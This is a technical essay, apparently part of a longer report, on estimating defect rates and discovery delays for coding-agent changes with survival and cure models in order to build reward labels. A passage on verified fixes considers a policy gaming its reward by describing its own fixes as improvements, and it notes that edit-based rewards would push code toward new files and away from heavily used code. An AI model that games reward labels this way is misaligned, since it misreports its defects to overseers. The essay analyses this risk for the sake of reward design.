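A single pull request causes much of the instability in Devin's hazard ratio. It added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, and later commits modified only 4.8% of them. Those 36,537 lines are 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the data. Across repositories, Devin's hazard ratio is 0.90 if each line counts once, 1.19 if each pull request does and 1.56 if each hunk does. Requiring eight months of follow-up raises the line-level ratio to 1.70 because it excludes 142 pull requests, including the one in pdfme. The longer follow-up doesn't explain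 the increase, since following the remaining pull requests for only five months gives 1.72.

The result for supervised agents is more consistent. Of 44 estimates, 42 are below 1, and there are more significant "longer" results than with shuffled labels. Copilot accounts for most of the effect.

Published findings were just as sensitive to study design when Rahman and colleagues re-ran five earlier designs on their data. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) had found that agent contributions were associated with more later change than human ones. In the re-run, lines written by Claude Code and Devin were less likely than human lines to survive three weeks after merge, while lines written by Codex and Copilot were more likely to. When agent and human code were compared within the same repository, the only remaining difference was that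 Copilot's code lasted longer.

### What a reward inherits

A study can publish all 88 results, but a team has to train its reward model on one set of labels, and the definition of failure behind those labels will shape what the model learns to reward. On pull requests from the same dataset, labels from Kraishan's revert flags would favor Codex over Devin, while labels from verified fixes would reverse that order.

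A reward model trained on labels that count any edit as a failure would mostly learn where code is located. In *Will It Survive?*, a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether later commits would modify it than its code was (AUC 0.78 against 0.70). In the follow-up study, lines in test files and newly created files had a hazard of modification about 40% lower than other lines. A reward that penalizes every edit would therefore encourage the policy to add new files and tests and avoid the frequently changed parts of a project, whether or not its code worked.

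Treating lines as independent also skews training. A loss that sums over lines gives the pdfme pull request 36,537 times the weight of a one-line fix. Dividing each line's weight by the number of lines in its pull request gives every pull request the same total weight. Pull requests from the same project are still not independent, so a comparison of two reward models needs standard errors clustered by repository.

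Verified fixes are the best of these failure events for a reward because they tie a later correction to a particular change. However, only 203 of 4,505 agent merges have one, and the policy may be able to influence these fixes. The same agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes on agent merges. AIDev decides whether a pull request is a fix from its title and description, which the agent may also have written. An agent that learned to describe its fixes as improvements would appear to have fewer defects. Nobody has reported this behavior, but Composer's switch to asking clarifying questions shows that a policy can find such gaps in a reward.

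### A minimal event record

Storing what happened to each change is safer than storing a verdict of "failed" or "sound", because a team can then relabel old data when it revises its definition of failure. Five fields are enough to start with, in addition to the identifiers of the change and its repository.

| Field | What to store | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Merge time | When the change reached the main branch | Starts the clock at the same point for every change |
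| Last observation time | The last successful check of the project's history | Limits what a clean record can show, and keeps a lost repository from looking like a clean one |
| Event type | Revert, verified fix, other edit, replacement by a refactoring, or none | Allows a later choice of failure event and keeps competing events apart from failures |
| Event time | When the revert, fix or edit merged | Gives the discovery delay and allows any observation window |
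| Exposure | Runs, users or days deployed, up to the event or the last observation | Separates code that has survived heavy use from code that nobody has run |

The event type should come with a link to the commit that produced the event, so that someone can check whether a revert undid this change. The event time is slightly later than the discovery of the defect, because a team finds a defect before it merges the fix. If there is a bug report, its date is closer to the time of discovery.

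A change can have more than one event, and each needs its own row. Suppose a formatter restyles a change three days after merge and a developer fixes a bug in it on day 40. A record that keeps only the first event would end on day 3 with a harmless edit, and the training data would omit the bug.

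## Estimating how fast defects come to light

A team that knows when each change merged, when somebody last checked it and what happened to it can estimate how failure events accumulate with age. Let C(t) be the share of all changes that have had no failure event by age t. This is the survival function for the whole population, whereas the S(t) used earlier covers only the defective changes. If π is the eventual defect rate, then C(t) = 1 − π + πS(t). The *cumulative incidence* is the probability that a failure event has happened by age t, which equals 1 − C(t) if nothing else can end a change's history. The hazard, or failure rate among changes that have not yet failed, can fall with age even when the remaining defects are no harder to find. In the example of 1,000 merged changes, a hidden defect always has about a 1.7% chance of surfacing in the next day, but the hazard falls from 0.33%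 a day at merge to 0.09% a day after 90 days because defective changes leave the group as they fail.

### Ten changes by hand

The standard way to estimate C(t) is the *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier analyzed in 1958. It grew out of life tables. Chen recounts that Edmond Halley used these tables to price annuities in 1693.

Suppose a team follows ten changes. It finds defects in three of them, at days 5, 20 and 60. The other seven were clean when the team last checked them, at days 10, 30, 30, 45, 90, 90 and 90.

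| Day | Changes still clean and under observation | Defects found | Share that get past this day | Estimate of C(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 60 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.59 |

The estimate drops only on days when the team finds a defect, by the fraction of changes still under observation that failed that day. The change last checked on day 10 counts among the ten on day 5 but not among the eight on day 20. By day 60, three more changes have left the calculation, so one failure among the remaining four lowers the estimate by a quarter. The result is 0.9 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 0.59.

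The naive estimate of the share of changes that stay clean for 60 days is 0.70, because seven of the ten have no known defect. This counts the change last checked on day 10 as if it had stayed clean for all 60 days. Dropping the four changes with too little follow-up gives three clean changes out of six, or 0.50, which is too low because it leaves out changes that were clean when last checked but still counts those that failed early. Ten changes are too few for a precise estimate. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for the standard error, gives a rough 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.98.

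The 0.59 estimates the share of changes not yet found defective at day 60, not the share that are sound. In the example of 1,000 changes, C(60) is 87.4% although only 80% of the changes are sound. The curve gives no estimate for ages beyond the longest follow-up, here 90 days.

The method assumes that changes that drop out of observation have the same future risk as those still observed. *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (2019) states this as independence between the event time and the censoring time. For a coding agent, the assumption can fail because the agent improves. Only older versions of the policy have changes that are 90 days old, so the late part of the curve describes those versions alone.

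### Letting the curve depend on the change

A Kaplan-Meier curve describes a group, but a reward model has to score individual changes. The *Cox model* lets the hazard depend on a change's features x:

h(t, x) = h₀(t) exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can take any shape, and β is a learned weight. If x is 1 for changes without tests and 0 for the rest, exp(β) is the hazard ratio between the two groups.

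To estimate β, we calculate the probability, at each failure, that the change that failed would be the one to fail out of all those still under observation. Suppose that two of the four changes left at day 60 have no tests, including the one that fails. With a hazard ratio of 2, the probability that the failure would fall on that change is 2/(2 + 2 + 1 + 1), or one in three, compared with one in four if the ratio is 1. The baseline hazard cancels out of this fraction, so we don't have to specify it. We then choose the β that maximizes the product of these fractions over all failures.

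The Cox model assumes that the hazard ratio between groups stays constant as changes age, which is often false for code. Suppose two groups of changes both have a 20% defect rate, but the code in one runs more often, so its defects take 20 days on average to surface instead of 60. At merge, the busy group's hazard is three times the other group's. By day 90, it is only about a sixth of the other group's, because the busy group has few hidden defects left. A Cox model fitted to the first few weeks would make the busy code look much worse, and a reward based on that ratio would penalize the policy for working on code that people use.

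*A Scalable Discrete-Time Survival Model for Neural Networks* (Gensheimer and Narasimhan, 2018) avoids this assumption. They also point out that training a neural network on the Cox objective poses a practical problem, because each failure's term depends on the network's output for every case that lasted longer, but networks usually train on small random batches.

Their model divides follow-up into intervals, and the network outputs a separate hazard for each one. Let h₁ be the probability of failing in the first interval, h₂ the probability of failing in the second after surviving the first, and so on. The likelihood of a failure in interval j is

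(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hⱼ₋₁) hⱼ

and the likelihood of a change that was last seen clean at the end of interval j is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hⱼ)

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. Suppose the network predicts hazards of 5%, 4% and 3% for three successive 30-day intervals. A change that fails in the third interval has a likelihood of 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.03, or 0.027, and a loss of 3.60. A change that is still clean after 90 days has a likelihood of 0.885 and a loss of 0.12. For a change last seen clean at day 30, only the first interval counts, and the loss is 0.05. Unobserved intervals add nothing to the loss, so training does not treat the change as having stayed clean through them.

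This is the same loss as for an ordinary binary classifier with one example per change per interval, labeled by whether the change failed in that interval. With no features, the best-fitting hazard in each interval is the number of failures divided by the number of changes at risk, as in the Kaplan-Meier calculation.

Wide intervals can exclude young changes from the estimate. Gensheimer and Narasimhan count a censored case as surviving an interval only if it lasted through at least half of that interval, so with 30-day intervals a ten-day-old change contributes nothing. In most of their experiments, they used 15 to 40 intervals that widened with age so that each held about the same number of events. They also offer a version for small datasets that restores the proportional-hazards constraint. This version may suit verified fixes, which are rare.

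### When a refactoring comes first

A refactoring can replace a change, or a team can delete the whole feature, before anyone finds a defect in the change. These are competing events because they prevent the failure event from happening. If a team records them as ordinary censoring, the Kaplan-Meier method treats the removed changes as if they would have kept failing at the same rate as the rest, so its estimate includes failures that can no longer occur. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that researchers have interpreted such estimates as probabilities in an ideal world without the competing events.

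Suppose that in the example of ten changes, refactorings replaced the three changes that left at days 30, 30 and 45. Each day on which a defect came to light then contributes the probability that a change was still clean and in place just before that day, multiplied by the share of remaining changes that failed that day. The cumulative incidence of defects is the sum of these contributions.

| Day | Event | Clean and in place just before | Added probability of a found defect |
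|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 10 fails | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 1 of 8 fails | 0.900 | 0.113 |
| 30 | 2 of 7 replaced | 0.788 | 0 |
| 45 | 1 of 5 replaced | 0.563 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 4 fails | 0.450 | 0.113 |

The probability that the team finds a defect by day 60 is 32.5%. Treating the refactorings as censoring gives 1 − 0.59, or 41%.

Two kinds of regression handle competing events. A *cause-specific* Cox model drops a change from the comparison once it is replaced, so the hazard at day 60 is one in four. A *Fine-Gray model* keeps replaced changes in the denominator because they can never fail, so the hazard is one in seven. With that denominator, the Kaplan-Meier product is 0.9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.675, and one minus this is again 32.5%. Fine-Gray hazard ratios therefore describe how a feature affects cumulative incidence, while cause-specific hazard ratios describe its effect on the hazard among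 code still in place.

Cumulative incidence has a drawback as a reward, because a policy whose code gets replaced within a week would have few failure events, however many defects the code contained. The cause-specific hazard reflects code quality better, but only if replacement is unrelated to hidden defects, and developers may well prefer to rewrite code they distrust. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the equivalent assumption in medicine untestable, since nobody can observe the event that the competing one prevented. Calculating both measures is safer.

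### Bug fixes in 182 repositories

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, applied these methods to code written by agents and humans in 182 open-source repositories with sustained agent activity. They followed commits merged between May 2025 and May 2026. For each added line, they found the first later commit to modify or remove it, if any. They classified that commit's purpose from its message and the files it changed, using a language model for unclear cases. One of the researchers also labeled 100 commits by hand, and these labels agreed closely with the classifier's (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

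Xia and Miller's Cox models found no statistically significant difference between the survival of agent and human code. The overall hazard ratio was 1.11, with a confidence interval that includes 1 (p = 0.45). In the raw data, 75.8% of agent lines survived the study period, compared with 65.6% of human lines, but the agent lines were younger on average and the two kinds of code were unevenly spread across projects. The models account for both by comparing lines of the same age within the same repository. They also adjust for file type and cluster the standard errors by repository.

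| Purpose of the later commit | Model | Agent-to-human ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Cox | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Any correction | Cox | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Any correction | Fine-Gray | 1.46 | 1.02–2.08 |
| Bug fix | Cox | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Revert | Cox | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |
| Refactoring | Fine-Gray | 0.75 | 0.54–1.04 |
| Style or formatting | Fine-Gray | 0.48 | 0.33–0.68 |
| Merge, release or version | Fine-Gray | 0.28 | 0.16–0.51 |

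Corrective commits (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) changed agent lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines. Within 180 days of merge, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Counting every edit hides this difference, because corrections are a small share of all edits and agent lines were less likely to be changed for formatting or a release. A reward based on all edits would score the two kinds of code about equally.

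The Cox and Fine-Gray ratios for corrections are almost the same, so the treatment of competing events matters little in this comparison. It would matter more when comparing two agents if teams rewrote one agent's code much more often than the other's.

The evidence for a corrective gap is moderate. The intervals barely exclude 1, and a bug-fixing commit can also change lines that were sound, so 4.0% is not a defect rate. However, the gap is in the same direction as in the within-repository comparison of verified fixes by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. For reverts alone, the interval is too wide to conclude much.

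The gap could also come partly from faster discovery. Agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agent lines, and a team that lets agents keep working on their own code may find its defects sooner. Fixes to both kinds of code accumulated fastest in the first few weeks, and the two curves then ran roughly parallel. Xia and Miller found no clear difference between the hazard ratios before and after day 21, but a year of data can't show what happens after that year.

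The results also varied widely between projects. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review was associated with a roughly 6% higher hazard of modification for agent lines relative to human ones. A delay curve or defect rate estimated in one project may therefore not fit another.

### How long defects stay hidden

Cabral, Minku and colleagues studied ten open-source projects in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*. The projects had histories of six to fourteen years, ending around the start of 2018. The researchers traced each bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug and measured the time from that change to the fix. The delays ranged from one day to 4,210 days, or about 11.5 years.

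The project medians ran from 15 to 416.5 days. Only four of the ten were below 90 days, and another four were between 97 and 117. Cabral and colleagues describe these eight as below or close to 90 days and use this to justify waiting 90 days before labeling a change clean. The slowest quarter of defects took at least 139.5 days to come to light in the fastest project and at least 1,030 days in the slowest.

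These delays are more spread out than those on the exponential curve in the example of 1,000 changes. The curve's median is 42 days, close to the 40 days in the Fabric8 project. But three quarters of the defects surface within 83 days on the curve, compared with 153.5 days in Fabric8. Waiting therefore reveals hidden defects more slowly than the example suggests. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reports the same pattern in two collections of Java and Python bugs. Developers fixed many bugs on the same day or within a week, and a fitted exponential curve underestimated the number that lasted for months or years.

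Bugs in the Linux kernel take much longer to come to light. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected about 125,000 fixes tagged with the commit that introduced the bug. The bugs lasted a median of 0.7 years and a mean of 2.1 years, and 13.5% lasted more than five years. The mean was 4.2 years in drivers for CAN, a network used mainly in vehicles, and 1.1 years in BPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel. Qu suggests that bugs in BPF are found faster because of heavy automated testing.

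All these delays include repair time. *SoK* (2026), a study of the life cycle of kernel bugs, measures repair time separately, from the first crash in an automated test to the patch. The median was 35 days and the mean 138, and 13% of the bugs took over a year. Data races (unsynchronized access to the same memory) were among the fastest to repair, with a median of 15 days, whereas Qu found that race conditions had stayed in the code for 5.1 years on average. Measuring from the bug report would rank these bugs very differently than measuring from the merge.

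Some defects may never produce a failure event. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 repositories as they stood in January 2025. A panel of language models judged about 85% of the reported bugs valid, but few matched bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two thirds of the valid bugs would stay unfixed for at least a decade at the maintainers' pace. A delay curve based on fixes therefore measures when maintainers act, and could shift quickly if teams start acting on reports from agents.

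### Why early data make delays look short

The simplest estimate of the delay, the average over defects found so far, is far too small when follow-up is short, because it includes only defects that surfaced before the cutoff. Statisticians call this *right truncation*.

In the example of 1,000 changes, the true mean delay is 60 days, but the 42 defects found in the first 14 days have an average delay of 6.7 days. The average over all defects found so far rises to 34 days at day 90 and 51 days at day 180, which is still too low. This underestimate is worse when the number of recent cases is growing, because more of the cases are too new to show a long delay. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains this for epidemics, and teams that are quickly expanding their use of agents have the same problem.

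Qu's data show the effect by year. Bugs introduced in 2014 lasted 3.9 years on average, those from 2018 lasted 1.7, and those from 2022 lasted 0.8. Qu notes that a bug from 2022 can't yet have lasted ten years, and prefers to compare the share found within one year, which rose from 31% for 2014 to 69% for 2022. But this share has a similar flaw, since it counts only bugs found by January 2026. If half of all bugs from 2022 surfaced within a year and 72% within four years, the table would show 69% even if discovery had not become any faster. The table also shows that no bugs from 2010 were found within a year, which is hard to believe and may reflect early fixes that didn't name the commit at fault.

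Including the clean changes avoids much of this bias. The Kaplan-Meier and discrete-time methods count every change that could have failed, so a short follow-up doesn't make discovery look fast. A collection of fixed bugs contains no clean changes, so the usual remedy is to condition on discovery by the cutoff. If f(t) is the density of the delay and F(c) is the probability of discovery by the cutoff c, each found defect contributes f(t)/F(c) to the likelihood instead of f(t).

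This correction removes the bias, but the missing information can still leave the estimate very imprecise. With 42 defects found within 14 days, a 95% interval for the mean delay would run from about 11 days to infinity.

Paina and colleagues applied the same correction to the bugs that were present in January 2025 and that maintainers fixed by July 2026. They measured time in bug-fixing commits because activity varied by a factor of two from month to month. They then fitted three curves to 2,445 bugs. The exponential has a constant hazard, the Weibull allows the hazard to rise or fall steadily with age, and the lognormal allows a much longer tail. Finally, they converted the results to years at the observed pace of fixing.

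| Bugs fixed | Exponential | Weibull | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 5,195 | 5,326 | 5,884 |
| Within 10 years | 7,197 | 7,471 | 9,389 |
| Eventually | 13,030 | 15,089 | 747,859 |

All three curves imply that after 18 months, maintainers had fixed fewer than half of the bugs they would fix within five years. But the delays are measured from the snapshot, when many quickly found bugs were already gone, so delays for new changes are probably shorter.

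When Paina and colleagues fitted the curves to just the first half of the commits, the lognormal came closest to the second half, predicting 1,008 fixes against the actual 1,049. The lognormal also puts the eventual total at almost 750,000 bugs, so a curve can fit the observed months well and still give an implausible total. Paina and colleagues note that a curve ending with the observation window would fit equally well and imply no further fixes.

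## Separating sound changes from undiscovered defects

Hazard models describe how failures accumulate over the ages a team has observed, but not how many changes will never fail. In the example of 1,000 merged changes, 200 have a defect, and the team has found 155 of them by day 90. A single constant hazard fitted to all 1,000 changes at that point gives a mean time to failure of 523 days and predicts 291 failures by day 180 and 752 within two years. The true numbers are 190 and 200. The predictions are too high because the model assumes that every change will eventually fail, while 800 of these never will.

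A hazard that varies with age would fit the first 90 days well, but it would still combine the defect rate with the speed of discovery. Code that hardly anyone runs can have a low hazard despite having many defects. A reward has to isolate the defect rate, because only that reflects how well the policy writes code.

### The mixture cure model

Medical statisticians have the same problem with cancer patients, some of whom will relapse and some of whom are cured. Their solution is the *mixture cure model*, which Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, trace back to papers from 1949 and 1952. Its formula is the earlier one for the share of changes still clean at age t, with p, the share that will eventually fail, in place of π:

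C(t) = 1 − p + p S(t)

Both p and S(t) can depend on a change's features x. Statisticians usually predict p(x) with logistic regression and the delay with a Cox model, so a feature can affect only one of them. For instance, good tests might lower p(x), while heavy traffic might shorten the delay without changing p(x).

*Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (2020) describes a related model that hardware engineers use, in which only a defective share of units is prone to early failure. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) fits this model to disk drives and estimates that share at 3.3% for a typical drive model. The paper cautions that the share is a parameter of the fitted distribution and that the data do not identify any particular drive as susceptible. Applied to code, the model likewise gives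 each clean change only a probability of being defective. In the disk drive study, the model also fitted past data slightly better than one with no susceptible group but did worse on held-out data, so a good fit is weak evidence that two separate groups exist.

### Chapelle's model in terms of code

Chapelle's advertising model has the same form. As Ktena and colleagues describe it, the model uses logistic regression for whether a purchase happens and an exponential distribution for the delay before it, with a rate λ(x) that depends on the features. Each term has a counterpart for code changes.

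| Symbol | Advertising | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | Click on an ad | Merge |
| x | Features of the ad and the user | Features of the change and its repository |
| p(x) | Probability of an eventual purchase | Probability of an eventual failure event |
| λ(x) | Rate at which eventual buyers buy | Rate at which hidden defects surface |
| d | Delay from click to purchase | Discovery delay |
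| e | Time since the click | Time at risk so far |

Training chooses the two models that make the observed history most likely. A change whose defect surfaced after d days contributes

p(x) λ(x) exp(−λ(x) d)

which is the probability that the change is defective times the probability density of discovery at exactly that delay. A change that is still clean after e days contributes

1 − p(x) + p(x) exp(−λ(x) e)

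because it is either sound or defective and still undiscovered.

The second expression gives a clean record more weight as it gets longer. With a 20% defect rate and a 60-day mean delay, a change that is clean at 14 days lowers the estimated defect rate only 17% as strongly as a change known to be sound. At 180 days, the figure is 94%.

### Estimating labels nobody has

Fitting p(x) would be ordinary classification if someone knew which clean changes were defective. The *expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm* gets around the missing labels by alternating between guessing them and refitting the models. Gigli and Stella (2024), in *Bootstrap Your Conversions*, write out the steps in a form that works with any delay curve:

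1. Start with rough estimates of the defect rate and the delay curve.
2. In the expectation step, give every change a weight w, the current probability that it is defective. For a found defect, w is 1. For a clean change, it is w = p S(e) / (1 − p + p S(e)).
3. In the maximization step, refit both models using these weights. The defect model sees each clean change twice, once labeled defective with weight w and once labeled sound with weight 1 − w. The delay model treats it as a censored case with weight w.
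4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop moving.

The weight in step 2 is the probability that a still-clean change is defective. It is calculated with the formula from the first section, except that p and S are now estimates, which improve with each round.

Without features, step 3 sets the new defect rate to the average weight. It sets the new mean delay to the weighted total of days observed, divided by the number of defects found. Suppose the team with 155 known defects at day 90 starts from the naive estimates, a defect rate of 15.5% and a mean delay of 34 days.

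| Round | Weight of each clean change | Hidden defects implied | Defect rate | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 15.5% | 34 days |
| 1 | 1.3% | 11 | 16.6% | 41 days |
| 2 | 2.1% | 18 | 17.3% | 45 days |
| 3 | 2.7% | 23 | 17.8% | 47 days |
| 10 | 4.5% | 38 | 19.3% | 56 days |
| Limit | 5.3% | 45 | 20.0% | 60 days |

Each round finds more hidden defects, which lengthens the estimated delay, and a longer delay makes more hidden defects plausible. The estimates approach the true values slowly. Developers can also maximize the likelihood directly by gradient descent. With either method, developers keep only the defect model after training, according to Ktena and colleagues.

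Fitting the two models together can be slow. In *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) took about 140 hours to train Chapelle's model on seven datasets from the advertising company Criteo. Their own method, which reweights the examples instead, took 2.1 hours and had a slightly lower prediction error.

### Delay curves without a fixed shape

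An exponential curve often describes real delays poorly. Purchases in the Criteo data follow a 24-hour cycle because people shop at certain times of day, and defects might surface in bursts after each release. The code delays measured so far also have much longer tails than an exponential curve.

Yoshikawa and Imai estimate the shape of the hazard from the data. They place bell-shaped bumps at even intervals along the time axis and add them up. The height of each bump depends on the features, so the shape can differ between ads. The EM steps stay the same. On 200 artificial cases with delays clustered around three different values, the method recovered all three peaks, which an exponential distribution cannot do.

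The bumps cover a limited stretch of time, and the hazard fades to zero after the last one. Some of the changes that the model classes as defective would then never fail, so p(x) is no longer exactly the share of changes that will fail. This drawback matters more for code than for ads.

Binning the delays is simpler. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) divides delays at the online retailer Alibaba into one-day bins, with a final bin for anything over a week. A neural network outputs a probability for each bin, and S(e) is the sum of the probabilities for the bins after day e. For code, the bins would have to widen with age to cover months or years.

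Gigli and Stella use a weighted Kaplan-Meier curve, which standard software can already compute.

The table compares flexible curves with Chapelle's exponential curve and a baseline that counts missing purchases as negatives. Log loss penalizes inaccurate probabilities, so lower is better. The production AUC compares items within a single user request.

| Data | Measure | Baseline | Exponential | Flexible |
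|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo, all campaigns | Log loss | 0.357 | 0.345 | 0.344 |
| Criteo, all campaigns | AUC | 0.735 | 0.742 | 0.739 |
| Criteo, recent campaigns | Log loss | 0.282 | 0.369 | 0.258 |
| Criteo, recent campaigns | AUC | 0.719 | 0.721 | 0.724 |
| Alibaba, public sample | AUC | 0.768 | 0.779 | 0.781 |
| Alibaba, production | AUC | 0.611 | 0.615 | 0.618 |

Flexible curves have a small advantage in most rows, but over all Criteo campaigns the two delay models differ by an amount well within the reported spread. At Alibaba, the winning model also made more use of the sequence of views, clicks and purchases, so the bins may not account for all of its advantage.

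The exponential model had a log loss of 0.369 on recent campaigns, much worse than ignoring delays. The test design may partly explain this, because Yoshikawa and Imai counted test purchases as negatives if they came after the test period's last day, which penalizes a model for correctly predicting late purchases. Yasui and colleagues tracked their test clicks for 30 days, and the exponential model beat the naive model, with a log loss of 0.399 against 0.408. Anyone testing such a model on code needs test changes old enough for their defects to have surfaced.

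Advertisers also keep delays short by counting only purchases made within a set window, which is seven days in the Alibaba data and 30 in Criteo's. Software teams can't set such a limit, because a bug counts however late it is found.

### Two defect rates that look the same

Suppose one agent's changes have a 20% defect rate and a mean discovery delay of 60 days, and another's have a 40% defect rate and a mean delay of 120 days.

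| Days since merge | Found per 1,000: 20% defective, 60-day mean | Found per 1,000: 40% defective, 120-day mean |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 42 | 44 |
| 90 | 155 | 211 |
| 180 | 190 | 311 |
| 365 | 200 | 381 |

At 14 days, the expected counts differ by about two, while each varies by about six due to chance. Early on, defects surface at a rate close to p times λ, which is 3.3 per 1,000 changes per day for both agents. The agents can be distinguished only by how this rate later slows as fewer hidden defects remain.

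The two agents should receive very different rewards. A change that is clean at 14 days has a 16.5% chance of being defective if the first agent wrote it and a 37.2% chance if the second did.

A team that fits the mixture model at 14 days may get a very wrong answer. In about one in three samples of 1,000 changes from the first agent, the best fit would be that every change is defective, with a mean delay of around 11 months. Berchenko (2026), in *Nuisance structure and the detection boundary for population size*, derives a similar result for a classic model of software faults, in which each fault surfaces independently at the same unknown rate. With 1,000 of 10,000 faults found, the estimated total still has an 18% chance of being infinite.

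This happens even when the exponential shape is correct. If the delay curve can take any shape, the data at 14 days fit every defect rate from 4.2% to 100% equally well, because a suitable curve can put the remaining discoveries after day 14. EM will still return an estimate, but that estimate can depend on the starting guess. If the first guess has no defects surfacing after day 14, every clean change gets a weight of zero and the estimate stays at 4.2%.

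*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two requirements for telling the two groups apart. The first is that different parameters produce different curves, which is true of the exponential and most other standard shapes. The second is that follow-up lasts until everyone who is going to fail has failed. Otherwise, a late censored case could belong to either group. The tutorial cites a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at two follow-up times, in which early cure-model estimates of mean survival could differ meaningfully from later ones, in no predictable direction.

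### What a plateau proves

When follow-up is long enough, the Kaplan-Meier curve levels off at the share of cases that never fail. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues show this with a leukemia trial of 261 patients. The last relapse, death or treatment failure came 4.6 years after enrollment, and follow-up continued to 7.3 years. The curve leveled off at 32.7%, close to the 32.2% that a mixture cure model estimated. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling.

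They also describe a numerical check that divides S(t), the share of eventual failures that have not yet happened at the end of follow-up, by C(t), the share of all cases that are still event-free. A ratio below 5% suggests that follow-up is sufficient. The first agent's changes would meet this standard after 193 days and the second's after 418. However, the check relies on the fitted delay curve, so it can wrongly suggest that follow-up is sufficient if the curve's tail is too short.

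*A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) points out that a long tail can also make the Kaplan-Meier curve look flat before it reaches its limit. This is a serious concern for code because some defects take years to surface. Formal tests don't fully solve the problem. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) found in simulations that a standard test indicates sufficient follow-up far more often than it should.

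Putter and Andersen simulated 5,000 patients, none of them cured, whose hazard rose and fell in a regular wave. When follow-up ended between times 2 and 3, the survival curve flattened at around 55%, and the usual tests wrongly indicated both a cured group and sufficient follow-up. When follow-up ended between times 6 and 7, the curve flattened at about 25%, and the tests gave the same wrong result.

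They concede that their curve looks contrived, but similar curves occur naturally in software. A bug in a year-end report can surface only when somebody runs the report. A change to that report merged in February will have a clean record for ten months, whatever the quality of the code.

A plateau can also appear because people have stopped looking. In one transplant study that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues examined, active follow-up ended after a year, and including later data changed their conclusion about whether a cure model was appropriate. A team that monitors new releases closely for a month and then moves on could produce the same pattern.

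Replacement can also create a false plateau. Putter and Andersen fitted a cure model to 1,406 leukemia patients, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. In the model, older patients appeared slightly more likely to be cured of relapse, but they were actually more likely to die first. Similarly, code that is rewritten early can appear sound because it was replaced before anyone found a defect.

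Even a true plateau shows only that some changes never produce a failure event, and those changes may still contain defects. Putter and Andersen give two models that predict exactly the same observations, although a feature doubles the odds of cure in one and halves them in the other. Suppose that two thirds of an agent's code changes never produce a failure. It could be that two thirds are sound and every defect surfaces, or that only one third are sound and half of the defective changes never produce a failure. No amount of follow-up can distinguish these two cases, so p(x) is only the probability of a defect that will surface.

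### Bringing in outside information

If a team knows the defect rate from another source, it can use early data to determine the delay. If it knows the delay, it can determine the defect rate. For example, with a known defect rate of 20%, finding 42 defects per 1,000 changes in 14 days implies a mean delay of about 60 days.

An audit can estimate the rate of defects among clean changes. If the team picked 100 clean changes at random two weeks after merge and tested them thoroughly enough to find every defect, it should find about 17 defective changes if the first agent wrote them and 37 if the second did, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A real audit will miss some defects, so its result is a lower bound. It will also find some that would never have caused a failure event, and the team has to decide whether those should count against the policy. Positive-unlabeled learning also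 has methods for estimating this rate.

Older changes can also help separate the defect rate from the discovery delay, which is hardest for the newest version of a policy because all its changes are recent. A team could estimate the delay curve from earlier versions and assume it still applies. That assumption is reasonable if discovery depends mainly on how heavily people use the code, but it would lead the team to underestimate the defect rate if the new version makes subtler mistakes that take longer to notice.

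The assumption also fails if the team starts testing harder. Discoveries then come faster for a reason unrelated to the code, which can hide the slowdown used to estimate how many defects remain. In Berchenko's model, the number of failures needed to distinguish a finite stock of N faults from an endless one grows as N^(2/3) when testing effort is constant and as N^(4/5) when effort follows an unknown trend. For 10,000 faults, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 460 failures with constant effort and 1,600 with an unknown trend. Berchenko notes that recording the trend can avoid the need for these additional failures, which is a good reason to log test runs and bug-hunting campaigns along with each change's exposure.

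## Learning from known defects and unlabeled changes

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning needs less information than the mixture cure model because it uses the changes that a team has found defective so far and ignores how long each discovery took. It also works with almost any classifier, including large neural networks, and researchers have tried it in reward learning. Its standard version assumes that every defect has had the same chance of discovery, which is false when changes differ in age.

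### Dividing by a constant

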